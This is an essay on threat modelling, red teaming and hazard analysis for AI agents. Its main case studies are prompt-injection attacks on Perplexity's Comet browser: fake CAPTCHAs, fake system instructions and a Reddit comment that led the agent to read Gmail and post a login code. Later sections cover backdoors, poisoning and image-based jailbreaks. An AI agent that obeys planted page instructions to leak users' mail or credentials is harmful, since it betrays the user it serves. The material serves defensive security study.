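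Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The assistant receives the page's text and can respond by calling a tool. The tool acts in the user's browser, where the user is already logged in to Gmail, so it can open the inbox and return the mail to the assistant. Another call can then open an address on a stranger's website and send the mail in the request.

An analyst can work all this out without writing an attack. The same reasoning applies to a bank account or a medical record, which the assistant could reach in the same way as Gmail. The diagram doesn't show whether Comet's assistant would obey instructions on a stranger's page, so the testers had to test that.

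### Five attacks and some spelling mistakes

The testers built five working exploits, each designed to make the assistant send mail from the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled. The exploits used four types of prompt injection. Summarisation instructions look like directions for summarising the page. A fake security mechanism looks like a check that the assistant has to pass, such as the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to keep out bots. Fake system instructions look like messages from the people who run the assistant, and a fake user request looks like a message from its user.

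| Exploit | Summarisation instructions | Fake security mechanism | Fake system instructions | Fake user request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | | ✓ | | |
| Page split into fragments | ✓ | | | |
| Fragments plus a threatening warning | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Security validator | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| User impersonation | ✓ | | | ✓ |

Many of the types worked particularly well together. But all five exploits look the same on a data-flow diagram, because each is text passing from a web page to the model.

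The threatening warning contained a few accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Most people would expect the opposite, since bad spelling is a familiar sign of a scam, and no threat-model diagram would have led anyone to test the spelling. Trail of Bits concludes that the exploit needs the mistakes. That may be too strong, because the company doesn't report how often it ran each version, and a language model can respond differently to the same text each time.

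The version with no warning worked, though a tester who had spelled everything correctly might have concluded from the failure that the assistant was hard to fool.

The threat model therefore showed where private data could leave, and the tests showed that the assistant would send it there and which wording made it do so. The testers may not have needed the diagram to find this attack. NIST had already described email assistants that forward their users' messages to an attacker, so an experienced tester might have attacked the inbox anyway. A more certain benefit of the diagram is that it also covers the accounts the testers did not attack.

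### What Brave found after the launch

Perplexity released Comet in July 2025. On 25 July, Brave, which was developing an agent for its own competing browser, reported a vulnerability in Comet to Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its language model without distinguishing the page's content from the user's instructions.

In one demonstration, an attacker hides instructions in a comment on Reddit, and a user asks Comet to summarise the discussion. The assistant looks up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requests a one-time login code, reads the code in Gmail, and posts the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the Perplexity account without the user doing anything beyond asking for the summary.

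Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix by 27 July. Brave tested it the next day and found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and a week later Brave published the details. Brave then tested further, found that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and reported it again.

PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying, "This vulnerability is fixed." The statement may refer to the attack that Brave demonstrated, while Brave's update concerns the wider class of attacks. Brave has a commercial interest in a rival's flaws, but its account gives specific details and dates, and it includes the August test that favoured Perplexity.

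### Whether Perplexity closed the gaps before launch

Trail of Bits quotes Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, as saying that its approach "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's attack followed almost the same path as the April attacks. Both began with a request for a summary, and in both the assistant read Gmail using the user's own login. But Brave's instructions came from a comment on a site the attacker didn't own, and the stolen data left in a public reply instead of a request to the attacker's server.

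If "these gaps" means the five exploits, the statement may well be true, although Trail of Bits doesn't publish any retest results. If it means the path from a stranger's text to the user's mail, the statement is false, because that path was open in July. The second reading matters more to users, who are no safer if an attacker can take the same mail with a different message. Perplexity may also have changed the browser between April and July, and Trail of Bits warns that a threat model can document only the risks present at the time, but finding this path didn't require an updated diagram.

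People outside the company had little information about Comet's security. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists no known third-party tests or audits of Comet.

Trail of Bits ends its account of the audit with five recommendations. One is to treat the user's input, the system's instructions and outside content as separate levels of trust, a separation Brave found missing. As with the email assistant, the model may still ignore labels that mark these levels. Another is to give the agent only the permissions it needs, as David C also advises. Chaikin and Sahib make the same point when they ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion.

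### A finer diagram

The two-zone diagram puts all the websites a user is logged in to in the same zone, so the step from Reddit to Gmail, which made Brave's attack serious, doesn't cross a boundary. By TRAIL's own membership test, the two sites belong in different zones, because somebody who can write a comment on Reddit doesn't automatically get access to the reader's inbox.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a better diagram for AI browsers in general, with four kinds of zone: the chat, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user deals with, and the rest of the internet. Every tool moves data between zones, and the company sorts the dangerous movements into four kinds.

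| Movement | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | The internet | The chat | The assistant reads a hostile page or PDF |
| Context in | A website the user is logged in to | The chat | The assistant reads the inbox |
| Reverse context in | The chat | The user's websites or history | The assistant logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| Context out | The chat | The internet | The assistant opens an address that contains private data |

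An attacker who uses injection alone can make the assistant tell the user something false. Adding context out lets them steal the chat, and adding context in as well lets them steal mail. Brave's attack and the April exploits all combine these three. Trail of Bits demonstrated every kind of movement on real AI browsers, but it doesn't name the browsers because the companies declined coordinated disclosure.

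Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading a user's data on another. An assistant gets around it by opening each site as the user would. Trail of Bits proposes extending the policy to assistants. The browser would keep a list of the sites whose content has entered the chat. If the list is empty, the assistant could make any request. If it has one site, the assistant could make requests only to that site. If it has two or more, the assistant could make no requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

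This rule would have stopped Brave's attack. Once the assistant had read the Reddit discussion, it could not have opened the Perplexity account or Gmail, whatever instructions the comment contained. But the rule also blocks ordinary tasks, such as buying from the cheaper of two shops after comparing their prices. It also doesn't prevent theft within a single site. In one of the company's tests, a malicious Instagram message got the assistant to collect contact names or parts of other messages, and an assistant able to use Instagram's chat could send them to the attacker there.

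Browser makers have not settled on any such rule. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a study of seven AI browsers, found that their designs varied widely. In the least restrictive, a malicious website whose prompt injection succeeded could still use the assistant to steal content from other sites.

### The case for letting a threat model direct the attacks

Comet's testers worked out where private data could go before choosing what to type. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red teams too rarely work this way, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming and 69 about conventional red teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning before an engagement, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities, or exploiting ordinary software. The conventional papers covered more of these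 stages, but none described an attack on an AI component.

The argument is that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. A team that tests only the model may spend its time on a difficult attack when an easy one is available elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues mention the criticism that some work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content, ignores whether people could find the same content with a web search. Red teaming takes a lot of labour, so they want teams to write down who the attacker is and what goals and resources they have, and to start with the most likely and most harmful attacks.

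The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe what researchers chose to publish, and researchers writing about a new attack have little reason to discuss planning. Commercial teams may do more threat modelling than the literature suggests. Trail of Bits, for example, used a threat model to guide its attacks on Comet.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, gives better evidence that testing the model alone can mislead. In the study, 15 models looked for prompt injections in web pages and, separately, carried out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had correctly flagged it when looking for attacks. A red team that only asked the model whether a page was hostile would have thought the model safer than it was.

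Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it, citing Microsoft's experience with 100 products among other work. But they use "red teaming" to mean more than an authorised attack. They trace it to Prussian war games and describe it as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, starting before there is anything to attack. At that stage, a red team might ask whether the product needs AI at all and what it must never be allowed to do. Much of this amounts to threat modelling. They also explicitly recommend threat modelling, particularly for failures that arise when several agents interact, which no test of a single component would reveal.

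Some researchers think AI differs so much from other software that the habits of conventional security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't distinguish between AI and other software, and that parts which are safe separately may be unsafe together. This is a good answer for Comet, where the harm came from connecting a model to a logged-in browser. It is less convincing for behaviour like the assistant's response to misspelled warnings, which the usual categories of software flaw don't cover. Majumdar and colleagues concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to probabilistic systems.

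### Looking only where the list points

A threat model can also narrow the search for vulnerabilities. Testers given a list of likely attacks tend to test what is on it, so they may miss whatever the analyst missed. All five Comet exploits began with a summary and ended in the user's Gmail.

Researchers later found several other ways to attack the browser. In October 2025, Brave reported that Comet's assistant would follow instructions written in almost invisible text in a screenshot. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) attributes this to the same failure to separate trusted from untrusted input. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report that instructions hidden in a link's web address could give an attacker access to connected email and calendars. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) describes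 attacks on AI browsers, including Comet, that could hijack the agent without a click, steal local files, or take over a password vault.

Most of these cases involve new ways for hostile text to reach the model, or new things for an attacker to steal once it gets there. A list of every route into the chat would have included screenshots and links, so these cases are a reason to make the list more thorough and don't show that lists are harmful.

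Two other findings strengthen the objection. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* reports that the security company Guardio showed Comet would buy a fake Apple Watch from a website most people would recognise as a likely scam. All four types of injection in the April audit make the assistant depart from its user's request, but Guardio's fake shop worked without this because the assistant was already trying to buy a watch. In November 2025, another company, SquareX, disclosed a hidden programming interface in Comet that could give an attacker control of the whole device. According to Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control*, Perplexity later fixed it without announcing the fix. Blaming the April testers for missing the interface would be unfair, since Perplexity had hired them to examine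 the AI features and the interface may not have existed yet. But a team that tests only a few scenarios will miss flaws outside them, even if every scenario is sound.

Brave's researchers, however, found their first flaw while comparing Comet with their own plans, apparently without Trail of Bits' threat model, and followed nearly the same path. This suggests that the model had not led the April testers in an unusual direction. Testers without a written list still have favourite attacks, which can narrow a search just as much without anyone noticing.

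The risk is greater when the list consists of known attack texts. Chen and colleagues collected more than 32,000 pages with injections from live websites, recorded between September 2025 and September 2026. Fake verification requests were common enough to need their own category, which suggests that the fake security checks in the April audit were realistic. They then tested unchanged injections from their collection on seven models in 1,024 tasks. The attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. When a program could revise a failed injection and try again, for up to 64 attempts, the success rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

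Replaying the old attacks also gave a misleading ranking, and a company that used it to choose a model would have chosen badly. Kimi K2 looked like one of the safest models because only 0.59% of the replayed attacks succeeded, but it was the easiest of the seven to attack once the program could adapt, with a success rate of 95.41%. Claude Sonnet 5 looked worse in the replay, at 2.05%, but was the most resistant to the adaptive attacks, at 30.66%. The program was a stronger attacker than most strangers would be, because it could study the agent's actions after each failure. The test also left out the strongest models in the study, such as GPT-6 Astra.

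The program changed the wording, formatting and position of each injection but kept the page, the task and the attacker's goal. A red team can likewise take attack paths from a threat model and let the testers choose the wording. This approach won't help with paths that nobody has listed. Even the collection of real injections has this limitation. It began with pages that an existing detector had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns, so it left out any injection that both methods missed.

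Majumdar and colleagues describe a similar problem before the 1973 war, when Israeli intelligence analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. After the war, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. A software company could do something similar at modest cost by giving some testers the product but not the threat model.

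## A language model's architecture: the 81 risks listed by BIML

The threat models of OpenClaw and Comet each describe one product. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia, instead analysed the kind of model used in such products, without examining a particular one. Its co-founder Gary McGraw, who came from a long career in software security, calls the method architectural risk analysis. The analyst searches a system's design for risks that come from how the parts work and fit together, rather than for bugs in individual lines of code. BIML acknowledges that people sometimes call the result a threat model.

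### Nine components, 78 risks

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) starts from a diagram of a generic system with nine components. In an assembly step, people and programs clean and label raw data and turn it into datasets for training, validation and testing. A learning algorithm turns the training data into a model, and an evaluation step measures how well the model works. Once the system is in use, an inference algorithm applies the model to inputs and produces outputs.

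The drawing fits almost any machine-learning system. McGraw and colleagues apply it to Google's translation system. The raw data there included Wikipedia articles and news sites, the inputs are sentences in one language, and the outputs are sentences in another.

BIML then goes through the components, labels each risk, and suggests controls for some of them. Raw data has the most entries, 13, and BIML considers data the most important thing to look at when securing such a system. Ten more risks apply to the system as a whole. One is that people stop paying attention to a component that raises too many false alarms. The stated total is 78, but the list has 79 entries because two share a number.

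Shostack reviewed the list in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog and found it hard to use in places. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". The entries also mix things an attacker could do, things that could go wrong, and the effects. He concluded that the work is "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". A team using STRIDE looks for threats in a diagram of its own system, whereas BIML's list provides risks that somebody else identified in a similar system. A team with little experience of machine learning may need the list more than STRIDE, although Shostack suspected that the list would work best for specialists in machine-learning security.

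### Four entries and the evidence for them

Poisoning is a risk because a model learns what to do from its data. If the developer collects that data from public sources, anyone who can write to those sources can influence the model. McGraw and colleagues therefore want developers to work out what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. Researchers had already published poisoning attacks by 2020, including some on financial forecasting. In a famous case outside the laboratory, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it learned from raw Twitter posts and became racist. McGraw and colleagues mention Tay under damage to public confidence, but it illustrates poisoning equally well.

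The Trojan risk on the list comes from reusing models. Many teams take a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with a smaller round of training. The adapted model may keep behaviour that the original's maker planted and can trigger later. Researchers had built models with such backdoors by 2020, though McGraw and colleagues still described the attack as a potential one.

Another entry, "training set reveal", concerns the finished model, whose parameters may store some of the training data itself. Someone who can only query the model can then try to recover private records, even if the original database is secure. Researchers have since extracted training data from large generative models. Farrow, who interviewed McGraw for the computing association USENIX, describes a 2023 conference talk in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini extracted almost exact copies of paintings from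 image models. McGraw adds that Carlini has done the same with text.

The risk called "looping" connects the outputs at one end of the architecture diagram to the raw data at the other. If a model's outputs go onto the public web and its developer collects raw data from the web, the model learns from its own outputs. In 2020 the evidence was a rumour that Google Translate had once trained on its own translations. By 2024 BIML had renamed the problem recursive pollution and ranked it first among the risks of language models.

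By then BIML could cite an experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, which *Nature* published later that year. It found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects, GlobeSt (2024) reports. According to Popular Science, the models ended up producing gibberish, but keeping original human text in the training data could stave this off. The finding covers only indiscriminate training. The essayist Gwern points out that developers commonly train new models on the output of older ones, and that this "does not seem especially harmful". The study confirmed that the mechanism exists but did not confirm BIML's ranking, which depends on how carelessly developers choose their data, and language models have kept improving since.

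### The 23 risks a customer can't inspect

BIML's analysis of large language models, published in January 2024, lists 81 risks and separates out those that arise while the developer is making the model. McGraw describes three stages of learning. The model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. People then correct its answers in a round of supervised training. Finally, the developer writes instructions that steer the model in conversation without changing it deeply.

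A company that buys access to the model sees little of this. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) reports that BIML tied 23 of the 81 risks to this black box. McGraw says companies such as Google and OpenAI make these risk decisions for their customers, who don't know what the risks are. For example, a team building an email assistant can decide whether it may send mail, but can't find out whether somebody poisoned the web pages the model learned from.

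BIML wants governments to regulate how companies build these models. McGraw has in mind a rule requiring developers to disclose what went into a model and how it was fine-tuned, like the list of ingredients on a can of food. He admits that such a list wouldn't explain how the model works, but says it would be better than nothing.

### "You cannot pen test your way to security"

That is McGraw's answer to people who hope that testers can make language models safe by attacking them. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and he puts attacks on a model's prompts in the same category. His argument comes from the early years of software security, when hackers published bugs, companies fixed them, and hackers found more, a cycle people called "penetrate and patch". In McGraw's account, companies got beyond it only by changing how they built software.

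McGraw sees the same mistake with language models. Testers attack a new model with the methods they know, and when nothing works, somebody declares the model secure. McGraw attributes this belief to NIST, which seems unfair, since NIST's 2025 taxonomy warns that a new attack can overturn an earlier result. His complaint applies better to some politicians. He was angry when the White House backed an event at which hackers would attack AI models, and Duo's *For AI Risk, 'The Real Answer Has to be Regulation'* quotes him calling the idea that red teaming could solve the problem "the dumbest thing I've ever heard in my life."

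BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) extends the argument to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998, when people talked mostly about penetration testing and buffer overflows, a common programming error, as they now talk about red teaming and prompt injection. Software companies later added code review, architectural risk analysis and development standards, and BIML expects AI to need something similar. In the meantime, it recommends cleaning up training data and applying good assurance processes.

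BIML argues that no benchmark score can replace this work, because security depends on the whole system and benchmarks don't measure even capability well. It cites researchers at UC Berkeley who got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Those benchmarks mostly measured ability, so the result is only indirect evidence about security. The replayed injections described in the Comet section are more directly relevant, because they made one of the easiest models to attack look like one of the safest. Schneier (2026), in *On AI Security*, called BIML's paper a "good report". Fortune (2026) found that people in the field hadn't agreed on what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure.

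### What Microsoft's testers found by attacking

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI red team. It records each finding in five parts: the system, the actor the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. An entry in a threat model has much the same parts. The main difference is that a red team's finding also includes the exact steps that reproduce the failure, which an analyst working from a diagram doesn't have.

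The actor may be an ordinary user. In one case, the testers held long conversations with a chatbot while posing as people in distress, including some who talked about harming themselves. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying either person's gender. They requested each scene 50 times and recorded by hand how the model drew the people. BIML's 2020 list already included discrimination by a black-box model. But people can learn whether this generator favours men as bosses, and how strongly, only by generating pictures and counting.

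A model that accepts both text and images is a clearer example. It usually refused requests for help with illegal activities when testers typed them, but often complied when they put the instructions in a picture. A diagram would show that both inputs reach the model, but not that the developer's safety training had worked much better on text than on images.

Tests can also show that a likely weakness is less serious than expected. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and testers found that it carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Before the tests, an analyst would have had good reason to list other languages as a weakness.

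Some cases did not need an attack to expose the vulnerability. One video-processing product used an outdated component that let a malicious file reach the company's internal resources. An inventory of components and their versions might have revealed this sooner.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and they distinguish red teaming from benchmarking because testers can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark yet measures. They therefore don't hold the view that McGraw ridicules, but they do disagree with him about repetition. Microsoft recommends "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack a model and developers fix it over several rounds, and used them on its Phi-3 models. These cycles look a lot like penetrate and patch. Bullwinkel and colleagues defend them as a way to make attacks more expensive, which is a reasonable aim, though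 more modest than security. They also expect layered defences and better design to make prompt injection largely manageable, as happened with the buffer overflow. McGraw wants better design too, but it is hard to get from testing alone.

### Unlimited inputs

McGraw's alternative also has a serious problem, because it is doubtful whether anyone can list what could go wrong with a language model by looking at its design. A conventional program does what its code specifies, so you can learn a good deal about its behaviour from a design document. A language model accepts any text, and its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that nobody wrote. Two models with identical architectures behave differently if they learned from different data.

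Nobody can list the inputs. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and reads only 1,000 of them at a time. The number of possible inputs is

50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

and real models read far more than that. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance at all of producing some output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it.

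Filtering the outputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. This means that no one can guarantee a perfect filter for every policy. The proof doesn't show how often filters fail in practice, and a narrow policy, such as a ban on one exact phrase, is easy to enforce.

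The best reply is that an analyst only needs to list kinds of failure and what each would lead to, not inputs. McGraw and colleagues do this when they sort known attacks by what the attacker targets and whether the attacker changes or extracts it.

| | Training data | Input | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker changes it | False data placed where a developer will collect it | An altered stop sign that a model reads as a speed limit | A public model with a hidden backdoor |
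| Attacker extracts it | Details of private records, recovered through queries | A patient's details, inferred from the dose a model recommends | A copy of the model, made by observing its answers |

The table has six cells regardless of how many inputs the model accepts. To work out the consequences, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output, and that a model given private information will reveal it. The analyst can then ignore the wording of the attack and look at what the output can do. As with the email assistant, removing a function rules out its consequences for all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs.

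### STRIDE for models

An existing checklist can help list the kinds of failure. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each of the six STRIDE categories a new meaning for AI.

| STRIDE category | Meaning for a model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonating a model | A site offers free access to a well-known model and records the code people paste in |
| Tampering | Poisoning the data or the model | Somebody plants hidden triggers in the training data |
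| Repudiation | Losing track of where outputs came from | Without logs, nobody can trace a harmful answer to its cause |
| Information disclosure | Recovering training data | Repeated queries reconstruct records from a medical model |
| Denial of service | Exhausting computing resources | Inputs make the model use as much energy and time as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Bypassing safety training | A jailbreak produces content that the model should refuse |

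A team should add the new meanings to the 1999 definitions rather than replace them, because the original definitions cover threats that the new ones miss. Tampering in the original sense, such as changing a message on its way to the model, is still possible. The email assistant can leak its owner's mail even if nobody recovers any training data. A stranger who gets the assistant to forward mail has gained the owner's powers, whether or not the model's safety training covers forwarding.

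Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot that read customers' emails. They identified injection through those emails as a major threat, then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. After the researchers removed markup from the emails and marked where each one began and ended, the rate fell to 15%.

They acknowledge that a single sandbox test is limited evidence. The threat they predicted was also well known by then, and they don't report attacks that adapt to the new defences. Some of the figures look rounded, since each kind of attack had 30 runs and neither 75% nor 85% of 30 is a whole number. Any departure from the chatbot's intended role counted as a success, so a successful attack could be quite mild. In the main example, the chatbot announced that it had given a customer administrator rights, but the paper doesn't describe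 any function that would have let it do so. This could have been a serious breach or only a false statement, depending on the rest of the system.

### What Microsoft changes in the procedure

In its 2026 guidance on threat modelling AI applications, Microsoft accepts that nobody can anticipate every misuse. Because the same input can produce different outputs, it tells teams to consider a range of likely behaviour as well as rare and severe failures. Teams should start from what they want to protect, including users' safety and their trust in the answers, and decide early what the system must never do. They should also list accidents, such as people relying on a wrong answer because the product makes errors hard to spot.

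Microsoft treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. For the email assistant, that means using the more detailed diagram, which shows the model and the program around it separately. Microsoft also warns against relying on simplified design documents, and asks for logs that show which input led to which action, since safeguards won't prevent every failure.

The biggest change is to the scoring. STRIDE-AI, like MATRA, multiplies likelihood by impact. On its five-point scales, tampering with a model's parameters has the lowest likelihood because it takes great resources. Even if the impact were catastrophic, the score would be

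1 × 5 = 5

which counts as low risk. Microsoft says that this kind of multiplication doesn't work at a large scale. If a model gives two billion answers a day, a failure that occurs once in a million answers happens 2,000 times a day. Its guidance therefore uses impact to set the priority, and likelihood to choose the response. Frequent failures need automatic controls, while rare ones may need a person to step in.

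Ranking risks by impact alone corrects a real fault, but it creates another for a team with limited time. In the OpenClaw case study, eight of the nine scenarios had high impact, so this method would barely have ranked them. Microsoft also overstates how much its approach differs from traditional threat modelling, which it says assumes teams can mitigate risks completely. Accepting a risk and recording why has long been a standard answer to Shostack's third question.

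### Where listing kinds of failure falls short

A list of risks can include only the kinds of failure that somebody already knows about, so experience with attacks improves it. BIML's 2020 list doesn't include prompt injection. The closest entry is a warning about the dangers of mixing data and commands. In hindsight that describes the flaw quite well, but the entry is about programming interfaces, and few readers in 2020 would have thought of a chatbot obeying an email. By 2024, after people had spent more than a year attacking chatbots, prompt manipulation was in BIML's top ten.

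A general entry also applies to every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. BIML concedes in its summary, reprinted in jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), that people choosing a model have no useful metrics to compare. BIML hopes that opening the black box would provide some. But even with complete records of the training data, people probably couldn't have predicted that one of the Comet attacks would fail once its spelling was corrected. To find out how often a model fails, somebody has to run it many times, which is one reason Microsoft's team automated much of its testing.

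The rule about arbitrary output works best when the harm depends on something the designer can restrict, such as a tool or a permission. It helps little with a chatbot that talks to people in distress, because the words themselves can do the harm. An analyst who assumes that the chatbot may say anything can only recommend not offering it or having a person check every reply. A company that wants to offer the chatbot anyway needs to know how often it says something dangerous to a person who isn't trying to trick it, which can't be determined from the architecture.

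## Harm without an attacker: hazard analysis of a tool-using agent

Some failures happen without an attacker, as when the OpenClaw assistant mistakenly cancelled paid bookings. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices look for such failures through hazard analysis, which covers harm from any cause, hostile or not. One established method is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed for aerospace and other engineered systems. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the standard instructions.

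STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or program gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. Thomas (2024) uses the example of a spacecraft that unfolds its legs as it comes in to land. The legs vibrate, a sensor registers the vibration as a touchdown, and the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. No part broke; the sensor responded to a real vibration, and the computer did what it should do after a landing.

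An analyst would start with the loss, in this case the crash, and then draw the computer, the thrusters and the signals between them. The analyst would next list commands that could be unsafe, such as switching off the thrusters in mid-air, and ask what could lead the computer to give each one. One possible cause is a false touchdown signal.

### A private appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, when they already have a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses the appointment.

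To find the losses, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and ask what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value timely communication, so late news of a change is a loss too. The gym whose booking queue fell outside MATRA would be on this list if the analyst thought of it. It is hard to think of everyone a general-purpose assistant like OpenClaw might affect, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to agents with one narrow task because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for anything broader.

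### Who controls what

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get. Doshi and colleagues go straight from losses to the behaviour that could cause them, but their description of the tools is enough to draw the diagram. The user controls the agent by adding events and answering its questions. The agent controls the calendar by changing events, and emails instructions to the attendees. The calendar returns the list of events to the agent as feedback.

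The drawing shows that some feedback is missing. Doshi and colleagues suggest that the agent could negotiate over email, but none of its three tools reads email. If Bob replies that he can't make 3 p.m., the agent never finds out. The user's feedback is limited too, because agreeing to a new time doesn't mean approving what the agent writes to Bob. A data-flow diagram would show the same parts, but an analyst using one checks the existing arrows and has less reason to notice a missing one.

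### Unsafe commands and their requirements

A command can be unsafe because it is missing, wrongly given, badly timed, or applied for the wrong length of time. The table applies this checklist to two of the agent's commands. Doshi and colleagues mention the leak, the late notice and the wrongly moved meeting. The other entries come from applying the checklist.

| Problem | Changing an event | Emailing the attendees |
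|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent leaves the clash in place | Bob never hears that the meeting has moved |
| Wrongly given | The agent moves a meeting that should have had priority | The email discloses the private appointment |
| Badly timed | The agent moves the meeting when Bob is already on his way | Bob hears about the change after noon |
| Wrong duration | The agent keeps moving the same meeting as new clashes appear | The agent stops after telling only some attendees |

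Each unsafe command implies a requirement. Preventing the leak requires that emails about a change contain only essential details of the event, and no private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user authorises it. Preventing the missing and late notices requires the agent to tell all the other attendees promptly whenever it changes an event.

### Asking why

The analyst then looks for causes. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, MIT and Google, 2026) sorts them by where the control loop goes wrong. Here is how that works when Bob doesn't learn of the change.

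| Where the fault lies | What happens |
|---|---|
| The controller's behaviour | The agent has the right list of attendees but leaves Bob out |
| The feedback | The calendar's list of attendees doesn't include Bob |
| The delivery of the command | The agent writes to Bob, but the mail server rejects the message |
| The response to the command | The message arrives, but Bob doesn't read it in time |

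Telling the agent to notify everyone addresses only the case where the agent itself fails to do so. In the other three cases, the agent does as it should and Bob still turns up at noon. Those cases need another requirement, such as that the agent check for Bob's reply and warn the user if there is none. To do this, the agent needs a tool that reads email.

### Rules outside the model

A language model might ignore a requirement, so Doshi and colleagues turn their requirements into rules that a separate program enforces before each tool call. Under the privacy rule, people who aren't attending an event may not see any of its details, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain information that its recipient isn't allowed to see. Under the notification rule, the agent must email every attendee immediately after each change to an event.

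The program can enforce the privacy rule only if private data are marked as such. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has only a few optional labels. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is verified. If a label is "unsure", the program prompts the user. They expect this to work for a company's own tools, but tools from an open market would need some further basis for trust.

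Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants. This is stronger evidence than many failed attacks would be, because it covers every sequence within the limit. But the result applies to a model of the agent and assumes that the labels are correct. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on real tool calls.

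The rules can also conflict with each other. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one cautious policy, blocking all email once the agent has listed the events. But the agent has to list the events to find a clash, so it could move Bob's meeting and then be unable to tell him. Read strictly, the privacy rule could also stop the agent from telling Bob the new time, because the agent picked 3 p.m. around the appointment and the time is therefore derived from private information. The user's "yes" could count as permission to share it, but somebody has to design the system that way. Doshi and colleagues also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which is more practical because Bob still gets his message.

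### When the controllers are people

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) worked through all four steps for a chatbot that recommends hiking trails by querying an online database. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss, and then merged the hazards into 50. They used the language model GPT-4o for much of the listing. Identifying hazards for all the losses took it a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

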